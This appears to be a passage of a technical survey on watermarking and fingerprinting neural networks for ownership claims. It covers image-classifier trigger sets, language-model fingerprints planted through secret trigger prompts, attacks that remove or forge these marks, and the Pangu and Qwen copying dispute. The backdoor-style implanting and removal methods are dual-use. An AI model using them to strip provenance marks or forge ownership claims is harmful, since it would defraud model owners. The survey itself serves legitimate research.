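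Examples that work this well on the owner's 36 models work less well on new ones. With the smallest alterations, unseen surrogates gave the expected wrong answer 85% of the time and unseen independent models gave it 42% of the time, whereas random guessing among ten classes would produce it only 10% of the time. At a 42% match rate, about 99% of innocent models would reach 30 matches, the number that counted as strong evidence when the labels were random. Lukas and colleagues used measurements to set the threshold at 63% for these alterations.

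They suggest two reasons for the high baseline. The examples often shift an image to a similar class, such as from cat to dog, and any model that misclassifies a cat is likely to label it a dog. Models trained on the same data also tend to share weaknesses. Larger alterations raised the surrogates to 98% but also raised the independent models to 75%, so the gap narrowed.

In a test on ten unseen models, the fingerprint separated surrogates from independent models perfectly. IPGuard, an earlier method that also uses examples near the decision boundary, did only slightly better than chance. Ten models are too few to establish a low rate of false accusation, because a test that wrongly accused a quarter of independent models would still clear ten in a row about 6% of the time. The fingerprint can also miss surrogates. Those that Lukas and colleagues trained from scratch to resist adversarial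 examples were as accurate as the original, but gave the expected answer only 15% of the time with slightly larger alterations.

In both methods, the owner makes the adversarial examples using a model it knows, can discard those that distinguish poorly between models, and sends a hundred to a model whose origin is in doubt. In adversarial-example tracing, the attacker makes the example, and the investigator has only that one input to work with.

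### Why surrogates lose the mark

Lukas and colleagues cite *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) as showing that the marks of Adi's and IBM's teams do not survive when someone trains a surrogate model. Suppose the rival sends 50,000 road photographs to a buyer's copy and trains a surrogate on the answers. None of the photographs is a trigger, and a marked model answers ordinary photographs much as an unmarked one does, so the answers contain almost no information about the trigger set. The surrogate learns to recognise signs but treats the triggers as any unrelated model would.

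Conferrable examples avoid this difficulty because they depend on the boundary between ordinary classes, which the student must copy to be useful. Other researchers have tried to give added marks the same advantage.

Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues published entangled watermarks in 2021. Their idea is to make the network process triggers with the same internal features that it uses for genuine images of the target class. As Qiu and colleagues note, the method relies on the soft nearest neighbour loss, which measures how thoroughly two groups of points are mixed:

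$$\ell=-\frac1N\sum_{i}\log\frac{\sum_{j\ne i,\;g_j=g_i}e^{-\|h_i-h_j\|^2/\tau}}{\sum_{k\ne i}e^{-\|h_i-h_k\|^2/\tau}}$$

Here $h_i$ is the vector of a hidden layer's activations for image $i$, $g_i$ records whether the image is a trigger or a genuine speed limit sign, and $\tau$ sets how quickly influence fades with distance. If the triggers and the genuine signs form separate clusters, almost all of each point's close neighbours belong to its own group, so the fraction is near 1 and the loss near 0. If two groups of equal size are fully mixed, the fraction is about one half and the loss about 0.69. The owner trains the network to classify correctly while making this loss large. A student that learns the features of speed limit signs from ordinary photographs should then also respond to the triggers, even with none in its training data.

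DAWN, which Szyller and colleagues proposed in 2019, marks the answers instead of the model. It sits between the model and its users and returns a deliberately wrong label for a small fraction of each client's queries. A secret function of the input selects these queries, so a client who repeats one gets the same wrong label again. If DAWN altered one answer in 200, an imitator who collected 50,000 answers would have about 250 wrong ones. Training on these answers would embed the trigger set in the student. The owner, who has kept a record of the altered queries, could use them to test a suspect model. Because different clients receive different wrong answers, the matches could also indicate which client collected them.

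Honest customers also receive some wrong answers, which may be tolerable for sorting holiday photographs but not for reading road signs in a moving car. DAWN does not help with the weights file on the forum, because the model behind the service carries no mark.

### Making the trigger exact

Networks generalise from triggers as they do from other training data. A model trained to label images with a certain stamp "speed limit" will usually do the same when the stamp is smudged or recoloured. Qiu and colleagues call these altered stamps approximate keys, and they help an attacker who has the weights but does not know the real stamp. The attacker searches for any small pattern that pushes ordinary images into one class, then trains the model to ignore it. If the pattern's effect is similar enough to the real stamp's, the real stamp stops working too.

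Qiu and colleagues' method, SEW, trains the model to distinguish the exact stamp from slightly altered copies. The stamp is a random patch of 6 by 6 pixels. The training data includes 100 images with the exact stamp and the chosen label, and an equal number of "cover samples". These carry the stamp with random noise added and keep their true label. For example, the model labels a stop sign with the exact patch as "speed limit", but still labels one with a slightly altered patch as "stop".

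The amount of noise matters. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the near misses were so similar to the real stamp that the model gave the chosen answer to only 53% of the triggers. With 1.0, they were so different that the model learned little from them. SEW therefore adjusts the noise $\sigma$ every 100 training steps, using ordinary images:

$$\sigma\leftarrow\sigma+\eta\,\big(p_{y}-\max_{j\neq y}p_j\big)$$

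The noise grows as long as the model gives the right class $y$ a higher probability than any other class, and settles where $y$ and the most likely other class have equal probability. Running the same procedure on the triggers, with the chosen label as $y$, measures how much noise the mark can withstand. Qiu and colleagues measure specificity by this value, and a lower value means a more exact mark.

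On CIFAR-10, the cover samples reduced the radius from 0.3569 to 0.0364, while accuracy fell from 93.03% to 92.79%. This shrinks the region of possible approximate keys by a factor of roughly $10^{107}$, because the patch consists of 108 numbers and volume scales with the 108th power of the radius. (Qiu and colleagues mistakenly write "$10^{108}$ orders of magnitude".) The factor does not mean that the mark is that much harder to remove.

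The removal tests are more informative. Qiu and colleagues ran three attacks that reconstruct a trigger and then train it away, called Dehydra, MOTH and FeatureRE. The percentages below show how many triggers still produced the chosen answer on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs:

| Mark | Noise withstood | After Dehydra | After MOTH | After FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "TEST" stamp | 0.3505 | 4% | 6% | 17% |
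| Unrelated images | 0.2702 | 5% | 54% | 7% |
| Noise pattern | 0.3677 | 4% | 22% | 4% |
| Entangled watermark | 0.3862 | 5% | 21% | 95% |
| ISSBA (a different hidden pattern in each image) | 0.0371 | 4% | 79% | 86% |
| SEW without cover samples | 0.3569 | 3% | 8% | 8% |
| SEW | 0.0364 | 99% | 98% | 98% |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison because their networks differ only in the cover samples, and the improvement between them is large. But specificity alone does not protect a mark, since Dehydra removed the ISSBA mark, which is almost as specific as SEW's.

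An exact trigger is also easier to disturb. A thief running a service could add noise to every incoming image to try to spoil the owner's stamp. When Qiu and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, only 15% of the triggers still worked, but the model's ordinary accuracy also fell from 92.97% to 62.56%, which would ruin the thief's service.

Qiu and colleagues did not test SEW against surrogate training. They argue that an imitator with enough data and computing power to train a surrogate would more likely build a model independently. The large distillation campaigns that US agencies allege suggest otherwise, at least for language models. SEW may also be poorly suited to this threat. An entangled watermark carries over to a surrogate because it shares features with ordinary images, whereas SEW trains the model to respond only to one exact patch and not to similar ones.

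## Marks in large language models

The seller of a language model can mark either the text it produces or the model itself. A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the writing, such as a slight preference for certain words, and it helps a reader judge whether an essay came from a particular model. An ownership watermark in the model helps the seller judge whether a chatbot runs on the seller's weights. Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, note that people often confuse the two. They reserve "watermarking" for text and "fingerprinting" for models.

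If the weights leak, a thief can run the model without the software that usually adds the text pattern during generation. A mark trained into the weights, however, is copied with them. Most of these marks use the trigger-set principle, with secret prompts instead of secret images.

### Strange prompts with a fixed reply

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after giving every token in its vocabulary a probability. To implant a mark, the seller fine-tunes the model until a secret prompt makes one chosen reply by far the most probable.

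*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) describes an early version for chatbot-style models. The seller writes ten prompts, each a jumble of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random tokens followed by the word "FINGERPRINT", and pairs them all with the same reply, the Japanese word for hedgehog. The seller then fine-tunes the model on these ten pairs and about fifty ordinary instructions, which keep it from producing nonsense. Fine-tuning a model with 13 billion weights took less than a minute on one graphics processor.

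The method has two main variants. In the first, the seller updates all the weights and can later check a suspect model through its public interface. In the second, the seller changes only the embeddings, the numbers that represent each token, and trains a small add-on network that it keeps private. Checking a suspect model then requires access to its weights.

Strange prompts have the advantage that no customer will type one by accident, but they are easy to recognise by their perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average of $-\log p$ over the tokens, where $p$ is the probability the model gave each token. *EverTracer* (Xu, Han and Xing, 2025) reports an average perplexity of 1,048 for these prompts and 48 for a standard set of ordinary instructions. A service could refuse any prompt with a perplexity above a few hundred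 and inconvenience few customers.

### Replies chosen by a hash

If the seller can choose the reply freely, a forger can pass off a model's existing answers as a planted mark, as with image triggers. In Chain & Hash, a cryptographic hash function chooses the replies:

1. The owner writes ten questions, either random tokens or natural but unusual questions, and a list of 256 short replies such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt".
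2. For each question, the owner hashes that question together with all ten questions and the full list of replies.
3. The last byte of the output is a number from 0 to 255 and picks the reply. Changing one word in one question changes the hash for all ten.
4. The owner fine-tunes the model on the resulting pairs.

Many services add their own instructions before a customer's prompt. An instruction to begin every answer with a certain word, for example, could hide the expected reply. Russinovich and colleagues therefore train each pair of question and reply under many such instructions, with a few random tokens before and after the question. An extra loss term keeps the model close to the original on other prompts.

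They count a suspect as marked if it gives at least two of the ten replies. In their measurements, an unmarked model gave an expected reply less than once in 1,000 tries. At that rate, an unrelated model passes with probability

$$1-(0.999)^{10}-10(0.001)(0.999)^9\approx 4.5\times10^{-5},$$

or about one in 22,000. A marked model that remembers each reply with probability 0.9 almost always passes.

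The low threshold helps the mark survive editing but weakens the protection against fraud. The chance that all ten hashed replies match what someone else's model already says is $256^{-10}$, or about $8\times10^{-25}$. Two matches are far easier to get. If a forger picks ten questions that the model already answers with phrases from the list, the hash will assign at least two of those answers by luck about once in 1,500 attempts, and the forger can make a new attempt by slightly changing a question. A judge would have to demand more matches, or accept only questions that the claimant had committed to in advance, as Adi's team required for image triggers.

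### How many marks a model can hold

A prompt is no longer secret once the seller has used it to prove a claim, so ten prompts allow only a few claims. Nasery and colleagues therefore looked for a way to embed thousands of marks in one model.

Earlier schemes could not do this with natural prompts because they paired them with random replies. Training a model to answer an ordinary question with an unrelated word requires a large change to its weights, and a few hundred such changes damage the model. Nasery and colleagues instead choose sensible but uncommon replies, using a procedure they call Perinucleus sampling. For the prompt "The best month to visit Norway is", an unmarked model might give June 45%, July 25%, August 12%, May 6%, September 4% and December 3%. The seller adds up the probabilities from the highest down until the total passes 80%, which covers June, July and August. The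 seller then picks one of the next three months at random, say September, and trains the model to prefer it.

The researchers used this method to put 24,576 marks into Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion weights, without a significant drop in performance on a set of standard benchmarks. When the marks instead paired English prompts with random replies, performance fell sharply beyond 256 marks. A copy carrying 8,192 marks kept over 60% of them after fine-tuning on Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions with answers.

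Two restraints during training protect the model's ordinary performance but weaken the marks. After each step, the seller moves the weights three-quarters of the way back towards the original, and a quarter of the training data is text that the original model wrote. With 1,024 marks, the restraints raised the benchmark average from 58.0 to 61.1 but reduced the share of marks that survived the Alpaca tuning from 97% to 77%.

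A large number also makes false matches less likely. An unrelated model gives any particular reply with probability at most 1/3, because the seller chose secretly among three candidates. Nasery and colleagues show that the chance of more than $m$ matches out of $M$ is then at most

$$\exp\left(-\frac{2}{M}\Big(m-\frac{M}{3}\Big)^2\right).$$

If half the marks match, this is $e^{-M/18}$, or about 57% for ten marks, 0.4% for 100 and less than $10^{-24}$ for 1,000. The true rates are lower because the unmarked model gave the chosen replies an average probability of 1.4%.

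The same abundance allows a seller to tell recipients apart. Nasery and colleagues give each mark to each copy at random with a fixed probability. In their example there are 2,048 marks, 2,048 copies and a probability of 0.243, so each copy carries about 498 marks. The seller sends all 2,048 prompts to a suspect service and, for every expected reply, adds a point to each copy that carries that mark. The true source scores about 498. Any other copy shares about a quarter of those marks and scores about 121, give or take 11. If fine-tuning had destroyed four marks in five, the scores would still be about 100 and 24. With ten marks per copy, the same loss would leave two, which is too few to single out one buyer among thousands. (Buyers who combine their copies make the task harder, and that threat is the reason each mark goes to many copies instead of one.)

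### Fine-tuning and merging

Most recent tests fine-tune the marked model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small set of additional ones. They also test merging, a cheap way to combine two models that share a base model. If $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are the differences between each model's weights and the base weights $\theta_0$, the simplest merge is

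$$\theta=\theta_0+\alpha\Delta_1+(1-\alpha)\Delta_2.$$

The mark is part of $\Delta_1$, so it weakens as $\alpha$ falls. A more selective method, TIES, keeps only the largest changes in each model and discards those whose signs conflict between models.

Several new schemes are designed to survive both treatments without strange prompts. EverTracer uses no triggers. The seller fine-tunes the model on 100 ordinary news texts and later tests whether a suspect model has memorised them. The test replaces some of the words in each text and measures how much the suspect model's probability for the text changes, compared with a reference model trained on similar articles. This works only if the suspect's service reveals its token probabilities, which many services don't. Xu, Han and Xing set the threshold so that at most 5% of unfamiliar texts count as memorised. After LoRA fine-tuning, between 15%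 and 98% of the seller's texts still counted as memorised, depending on the model and the data.

Xu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *KinGuard*, train the model on more than 300 short secret texts about six invented people in two families. To check a suspect model, they give it the first half of each text and score its continuation against the real second half. They compute the probability that a secret text scores higher than a text the model has not seen. Chance is 50%, and an unmarked Llama 2 scored 55%. The marked Llama 2 scored 98% after fine-tuning on one data set but 62% after another. The marked Qwen2.5 never fell below 92%.

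*DNF* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a mark that requires two cues at once: a style, such as Shakespearean English or computer code, and a hidden signal within it, such as a particular variable name. Training examples with only one cue get a normal answer, so that the mark rarely appears by accident. On Mistral-7B, the Shakespearean version still worked for 76% of triggers after fine-tuning on one data set and 89% after fine-tuning on another. The code version worked for 34% and 98% of triggers, respectively.

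*ForgetMark* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to forget 100 answers it used to give and uses the gaps as the mark. Further training slowly brings the answers back. The share of gaps still detectable from the model's probabilities fell to 87% after 1,000 steps, 61% after 5,000 and 23% after 20,000.

Three of these papers merged a marked Mistral-7B with Mistral's own instruction-tuned version by the simple formula above. The figures show how much of each mark remained:

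| Mark | 70% marked model | 50% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | 100% | 87.5% | 0% |
| Chain & Hash | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| DNF, Shakespearean | 100% | 97% | 0% |
| EverTracer, news texts | 93% | 87% | 66% |
| ForgetMark | 100% | 100% | 89% |

Merging with TIES damaged most of the marks less. Instructional Fingerprinting kept 62.5% of its triggers when the marked model made up only 10% of the mixture, but Chain & Hash lost nearly all of its triggers even when the marked model made up 90%.

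Chain & Hash also had 0% survival in nearly every fine-tuning test, but Russinovich and colleagues reported that their mark usually persists. The newer papers describe the version they tested as ten question-and-answer pairs. The original method also trains each question with random padding and under varied instructions or prompt formats to make the mark durable, so the full method may survive fine-tuning better than these tests suggest.

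Quantization was a milder test. *CTCC* (2025) reports that both Instructional Fingerprinting and Chain & Hash kept at least 90% of their triggers at 4 bits per weight. CTCC's own trigger is a contradiction between two messages, such as a user saying they dislike drinking water and then mentioning that they drank three bottles. The model learns this rule rather than a fixed list of triggers, so the seller can write new ones after an old one becomes public.

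### Why two papers disagree

KinGuard calls Instructional Fingerprinting unreliable after fine-tuning, while DNF reports that every trigger survived. The two papers tested different models and used different training data, and either difference could explain the disagreement. EverTracer helps separate the two because it includes models from both papers.

| Test | Model | LoRA fine-tuning | Triggers that still worked |
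|---|---|---|---|
| KinGuard | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B | Alpaca (52,000 examples), ShareGPT (6,000), Dolly (15,000), two passes each | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| KinGuard | Qwen2.5 7B | The same | 12.5%, 87.5%, 37.5% |
| DNF | Mistral 7B | First 5,000 examples of Dolly; first 5,000 of UltraChat | 100%, 100% |
| EverTracer | Mistral 7B | Alpaca, one pass; ShareGPT and Dolly, two passes | 100%, 75%, 100% |
| EverTracer | Falcon 7B | The same | 50%, 25%, 50% |
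| EverTracer | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B | The same | 0%, 0%, 0% |

The base model accounts for most of the gap, although DNF's fine-tuning was also lighter. EverTracer trained the same Mistral model on all 15,000 Dolly examples twice and found every trigger intact. The same fine-tuning removed every trigger from both Llama models. None of the papers explains why the triggers survive in Mistral but not in Llama.

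The amount of training has a less regular effect. On Qwen, the smallest data set did the least damage and the largest did the most, but on Mistral and Falcon the smallest did the most. The percentages are also coarse because, according to *ForgetMark*, this version of the mark uses eight prompts. The drop from 100% to 75% on Mistral is therefore a loss of two prompts.

How the seller implants the mark matters less here. *EverTracer* suggests that LoRA may make the mark less durable than updating all the weights does. It also notes that the original paper's near-perfect survival figures came from the variant with a private add-on, while the mark survived only about 40% of the time in the full fine-tuning variant. But DNF also used LoRA to implant its mark and lost nothing.

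The three papers are not fully independent evidence. Zhenhua Xu is the first author of all three, and each compares the older mark with a new one from the same group. KinGuard's Llama results for the older marks also match EverTracer's exactly, including those for prompts with randomly deleted characters, so they may come from the same runs. "Unreliable" is still the better general description, because survival ranges from none to all across models of similar size. A seller can test how well a mark survives in its own model by fine-tuning a marked copy before release.

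A mark that survives fine-tuning or merging may still fail against someone trying to defeat it. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, tested ten published schemes against an opponent who has the weights and knows how the scheme works, but does not know the secret prompts. After the attacks, every check failed for eight of the ten schemes, including Instructional Fingerprinting, Chain & Hash and the Perinucleus marks that Nasery had helped to design, while the models remained useful to ordinary customers.

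### Fingerprints that nobody added

A seller that released a model without a mark can still look for an intrinsic fingerprint. If the suspect model's weights are available, the seller can measure how far they are from its own. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only a little, whereas separately trained models start from different random weights and end up far apart.

*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* tested direct comparison with Llama 2 and fourteen other models of the same size and architecture. Three unrelated models were at average distances of 115 to 145 per layer from Llama 2. Seven of the eleven derivatives were closer than 10, and three more were between 82 and 94. The last, the mathematics model Llemma, was at 189, further away than any unrelated model. The researchers conclude that direct comparison is not feasible. That is a little strong, since a threshold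 of 100 would have identified ten of the eleven derivatives and flagged no unrelated model. But three unrelated models are too few to establish a safe threshold, and heavy retraining can clearly hide a real descendant.

Plain distance also fails if a thief reorders the neurons, so some methods use quantities that reordering leaves unchanged. HuRef computes them from the weight matrices. REEF runs the same texts through both models and measures how similarly their activations group the texts.

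If the seller can only query a suspect model through a service, it can search for prompts that its own unmodified model answers in a peculiar way. These prompts are similar to conferrable examples for image classifiers. ProFlingo, for example, puts an optimised string of characters before a simple question to produce a wrong answer. In EverTracer's tests, 65% to 100% of ProFlingo's prompts still worked after fine-tuning, but their perplexity was above 11,000.

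Outsiders have identified at least one copied model from its behaviour alone. In 2024 the makers of Llama3-V released it without crediting the model it came from, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. According to Nasery, Contente and colleagues, outsiders compared the two models' behaviour, and the makers eventually withdrew Llama3-V.

### The Pangu and Qwen dispute

A more contested case began in July 2025, when an anonymous group called HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub. The group argued that Huawei had built its Pangu Pro MoE model by further training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Both companies had published the models' weights, so anyone could compare them.

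HonestAGI compared the two models' attention matrices, the weights that determine how each token draws on the others. For each type of matrix, it calculated the standard deviation of the entries in every layer, which gave a curve from the first layer to the last. It reported a correlation of 0.927 between the two models' curves, where 1 would mean the same shape.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which develops Pangu, denied the charge. It said that it had not made the model by further training another company's model and that the architecture contained important innovations. The lab acknowledged using some open-source code from others and said it had followed the licences.

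The technical objection was that two models might correlate highly even if neither was copied from the other. Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, regardless of their size. Suppose the standard deviations in four layers are 0.020, 0.022, 0.025 and 0.030 in one model and 0.031, 0.034, 0.036 and 0.044 in another. The values differ in every layer, but the correlation is 0.99 because both curves rise with depth. If transformers of similar design tend to develop similar curves, a high correlation is weak evidence of copying. Critics on GitHub argued that the same calculation gave high values for pairs of models that nobody had accused of copying.

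An anonymous writer who claimed to work on Pangu then alleged that colleagues had reused Qwen models, but the writer's identity and account remained unverified. The exchange established that the two curves were similar, but not whether Huawei had copied anything. For stronger evidence, an investigator would need to know how this correlation is distributed across many independently trained models of the same depth, or to find matching individual weights after putting both models' weights in the same order and scale. Huawei's training records could also have shown directly whether copying took place.

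## Removal tests and false ownership claims

Critics of the Pangu accusation argued that unrelated models also scored highly on the test. An added watermark can likewise be falsely detected in an unrelated model, or missed in a stolen one. A judge who requires fewer matches will rule against more thieves, but also against more innocent firms.

### Eleven marks under the same attacks

Designers usually test a new mark against a few attacks of their own choosing. Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, instead tested eleven published marks for image classifiers against one large collection of attacks. (Nils Lukas also led the work on conferrable examples.) Three of the marks sit in weights or activations: Uchida's, DeepSigns and DeepMarks. The others are Adi's abstract images, IBM's three kinds of trigger, frontier stitching, entangled watermarks, DAWN, and Blackmarks, which also relies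 on adversarial examples. The attacks fall into three classes:

- Input preprocessing alters each image before the stolen model receives it, for instance by blurring or compressing it.
- Model modification changes the stolen weights, for instance by fine-tuning or pruning.
- Model extraction trains a surrogate on the stolen model's answers.

An attack succeeded if the mark fell below the detection threshold and the model lost no more than five percentage points of accuracy. To set the thresholds, the researchers generated 100 random keys per scheme and tried to read them from 30 unmarked networks for CIFAR-10 and 20 for ImageNet. They chose the level that an unmarked network would exceed 5% of the time. For Adi's images on CIFAR-10, this was about 15 matches in 100, half the number that counted as strong evidence in the earlier calculation. A stricter threshold would have made the marks even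 easier to remove.

None of the eleven watermarks withstood every attack. Removing a watermark lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it lowered accuracy by three points for the entangled watermark and by at most two for the rest.

Input preprocessing seldom removed a mark by itself. Model modification removed all of them except the entangled watermark on ImageNet. Extraction was the most effective class overall. No single attack removed all eleven marks on ImageNet, but a combination of two did so on both data sets. It joined transfer learning, in which the surrogate starts from a network trained for another task, with label smoothing, which discourages overconfident answers. (The paper also describes transfer learning alone as sufficient on CIFAR-10, though the results table lists DAWN as surviving it there.)

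The attacks were cheap. At the cloud prices Lukas and colleagues quote, training an ImageNet network from scratch cost about \$43 and transfer learning about \$10. Data was the larger obstacle. Extraction needed at least 500,000 relevant images to succeed on ImageNet, although about 5,000 were enough for transfer learning on CIFAR-10. The images did not need labels, because the stolen model supplied them. When the attacker only had images from another domain, almost all the CIFAR-10 marks survived and the ImageNet surrogates were too inaccurate to be useful. A rival of the sign seller could easily collect road photographs, and stealing the model would mainly save the cost of labelling them.

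The attackers knew the network's architecture and which scheme the owner had used, and for extraction they also had the whole training set without its labels. Thieves without these advantages might do worse.

Neural structural obfuscation later extended the result to weight and activation marks, and attacks by Nasery, Contente and colleagues extended it to language models. SEW's exact trigger held up better, but the SEW tests left out extraction, the most damaging class of attack in the 2021 comparison. Lukas and colleagues do not conclude that watermarking is impossible, and they call some fingerprinting methods promising.

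### Two valid keys for one model

Suppose all the bits of the seller's mark in the forum file still read correctly. The person who posted the file then claims to have trained the model, and produces a different secret matrix and set of bits that also match perfectly. This forgery doesn't require any change to the model. Fan, Ng and Chan (2019) call it an ambiguity attack in *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification*.

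The toy layer from the discussion of Uchida's scheme shows how easy this is. After marking, its averaged weights were about (0.58, −0.14, −0.02, 0.00), and the owner's matrix read the bits 1, 0, 1. A forger wants the same weights to give 0, 1, 1. The forger draws each row of a new matrix at random, computes its sum, and reverses every sign in the row if the sum gives the wrong bit:

| Random row | Sum | Bit wanted | Row the forger keeps | New sum |
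|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, −1) | 0.56 | 0 | (−1, 0, −1, 1) | −0.56 |
| (0, 1, −1, 2) | −0.12 | 1 | (0, −1, 1, −2) | 0.12 |
| (1, 2, 0, 1) | 0.30 | 1 | (1, 2, 0, 1) | 0.30 |

The forged key produces 0, 1, 1 without error. For a 256-bit mark, the forger computes 256 sums and reverses about half the rows. Because the forger fitted the key to the weights, a perfect match was certain, and the coin-toss odds of $2^{-256}$ do not apply.

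Fan and colleagues forged their matrix by holding the network's weights fixed and training the matrix by gradient descent. The forgery took about 50 seconds, or 2.5% of the time needed to train the network, and required no training images. All 256 forged bits matched, and they still matched after the network was fine-tuned on two other image datasets. The entries of the forged matrix were hardly distinguishable from those of the real one.

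Trigger sets were just as easy to forge. Fan and colleagues forged one in about 100 seconds by adding faint noise to images until the network gave each image the label they had picked. Fine-tuning the network for CIFAR-100 left 25.0% of the real triggers and 27.8% of the forged ones working, so a judge could not identify the genuine set by how well it survived fine-tuning.

Fan and colleagues trace the problem to the fact that a watermarked model recognises pictures equally well whichever key somebody presents. They argue that a forger can always construct a second key under this condition. Their answer is to make the model's accuracy depend on the key, which they call a passport. Many networks contain layers that rescale and shift each channel's activations $h$:

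$$h' = \gamma h + \beta$$

$\gamma$ and $\beta$ are normally weights, but in a passport layer the network computes them from the owner's secret passport, which may be a set of images. Each claimant gives the judge a passport, and the judge runs the model with it. The model has normal accuracy with the genuine passport and should perform very poorly with a forged one.

In 2023, however, Yiming Chen and colleagues made substitute passports that preserved the network's accuracy. They could do this because a network can perform well with quite different values of $\gamma$ and $\beta$.

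### Deriving the mark from the key

A forger can also be stopped from choosing the matrix and the bits separately. In NeuralMark, which Yao, Song and Jin (2025), in *Hashed Watermark as a Filter*, designed for marks in the weights, the bits are a cryptographic hash of the matrix:

1. The owner draws a random secret matrix and hashes it to get 256 bits.
2. The owner lists the weights of one layer, writes the bits repeatedly underneath, and keeps only the weights that stand above a 1. The owner repeats this on the shortened list, four times in all for image networks.
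3. The owner averages the remaining weights in groups and trains the bits into these averages, much as in Uchida's scheme.
4. A judge accepts the claim if at least 226 of the 256 bits match and the bits really are the hash of the matrix.

If a forger now reverses the signs in one row, the hash produces an unrelated set of bits and the forger has to start again. The chance that any one attempt reaches 226 matches is

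$$2^{-256}\sum_{i=0}^{30}\binom{256}{i}\approx 2^{-126}.$$

Yao and colleagues state a bound of $2^{-128}$, which would in fact require 227 matches, but the difference has no practical importance.

In experiments, forged keys matched 100% of the bits in a version of Uchida's scheme and about 49% in NeuralMark. The 49% comes from ten sets of random bits, so it confirms only that random guessing matches about half the bits. Protection against a cleverer forger depends on the hash function.

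The filtering in step 2 addresses a different threat, in which a thief trains a second mark into the model to overwrite the first. For example, with 16 weights, an owner whose bits are 1010 and a thief whose bits are 0110 each keep eight weights after one pass, four of them in common. After two passes, each keeps four and they share none. The thief's training therefore mostly changes weights that the owner's mark does not use.

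Yao and colleagues gave the thief's mark up to 1,000 times the weight of the owner's during training. When they retrained a CIFAR-100 network for CIFAR-10 in this way, all of NeuralMark's bits survived, compared with 53.9% for the version of Uchida's scheme they tested. Much more aggressive training, with a learning rate of 0.1, left only 60.5% of the bits intact in a network retrained from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, but it also reduced the network's accuracy to about 52%, from roughly 72% under gentler settings.

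If the owner's mark survives, the owner can show the judge a copy that contains only that mark, while the thief has only copies that contain both marks. This settles the dispute without any record of dates. But NeuralMark selects weights by their position in the layer, so reordering neurons, which defeated earlier schemes, would probably defeat it too. Yao and colleagues list forging, overwriting, fine-tuning and pruning as threats, but not reordering.

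### False claims prepared in advance

A dated record also counters ambiguity attacks. Suppose the seller publishes a commitment to its model and key on 1 March and releases the model in April. A thief who builds a key from the released weights cannot have a commitment dated before April, so the seller wins the dispute.

*False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that registration dates do not stop every dishonest claim. In its attack, the accuser trains a model on data similar to the victim's, makes 100 adversarial examples that fool it, and registers them with the wrong labels as a trigger set before the victim has trained its model. Because adversarial examples often transfer, the victim's model may later give the same wrong answers. The accuser improves the odds by making examples that also fool several other independent models, whereas an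 honest owner selecting conferrable examples avoids those that fool independent models.

This looks to an outsider like an ordinary trigger set with a valid date. The commitment proves that nobody has changed the labels since that date, but not that they were drawn at random.

Liu and colleagues tested their attacks on six schemes against two main thresholds. The ordinary threshold is the average score of independent models and genuine surrogates on honest triggers. The strict threshold is the lowest score among the surrogates, so it catches every surrogate in the sample. The figures below show the percentage of triggers that matched on two independent models. One was a CIFAR-10 network whose architecture and training images differed from the accuser's. The other was Rekognition, Amazon's commercial face-analysis service, whose architecture and training data the team did not know.

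| Scheme | CIFAR-10 thresholds (ordinary, strict) | Innocent CIFAR-10 model | Face thresholds (ordinary, strict) | Amazon Rekognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adi's abstract images | 29.0, 48.0 | 94.3 | 42.4, 59.0 | 68.4 |
| Entangled watermark | 32.9, 64.0 | 69.3 | 2.9, 2.0 | 68.0 |
| Li's blind watermark (triggers that resemble ordinary images) | 61.5, 100 | 94.3 | 55.5, 56.0 | 68.4 |
| DAWN | 38.5, 76.0 | 69.3 | 26.0, 45.0 | 68.0 |
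| Conferrable examples | 57.5, 87.0 | 94.3 | 28.5, 36.0 | 68.4 |

Every false claim passed the ordinary threshold. The strict threshold rejected false claims against the CIFAR-10 model only for Li's scheme and DAWN, and it rejected none against the Amazon model. (Liu and colleagues name Li's scheme as the only exception, but their figures for DAWN on CIFAR-10 also fall below the strict threshold.) Where a false claim passed the strict threshold, the model that had not been stolen matched the false claimant's triggers more often than some stolen models match their real owners' triggers, so no threshold can separate stolen models from others in those cases.

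The sixth scheme, dataset inference, tests whether a suspect model has learned from the owner's training data. The false claims raised its score on innocent models to between 98.6% and 100% of the maximum. But an independent CIFAR-10 model could reach 90% with honest evidence, so the test was unreliable even without an attack.

An accuser's model with only 75.0% accuracy was enough to pass every ordinary threshold against a CIFAR-10 model with 86.3% accuracy. Making the triggers took less than 20 minutes, not counting the time to train the helper models. The accuser does need data similar to the victim's, so a company that trains on rare or private data may be safer than one that trains on photographs of road signs.

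*FIT-Print* (2025) describes similar problems with three fingerprinting methods that compare models by their answers to test samples. After a false-claim attack, independent models were on average about as close to the accuser's model as real derivatives were, or closer. False matches can also occur without a dishonest accuser. *WGLE* (Li and Liu, 2025) tested a fingerprint for graph neural networks, which process data such as social networks, and found that it flagged some independently trained models under heavy pruning.

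### What a judge could require

A timestamped commitment needs a registry, either a trusted organisation or a blockchain, and helps only owners who have registered their models. In 2023 Liu and colleagues knew of no model with such a timestamp. A thief who registered a stolen model before its owner did would have the earlier date.

Without dates, false claims also become easier to make and harder to detect, because the accuser can query the victim's finished model and make triggers that fool only that model.

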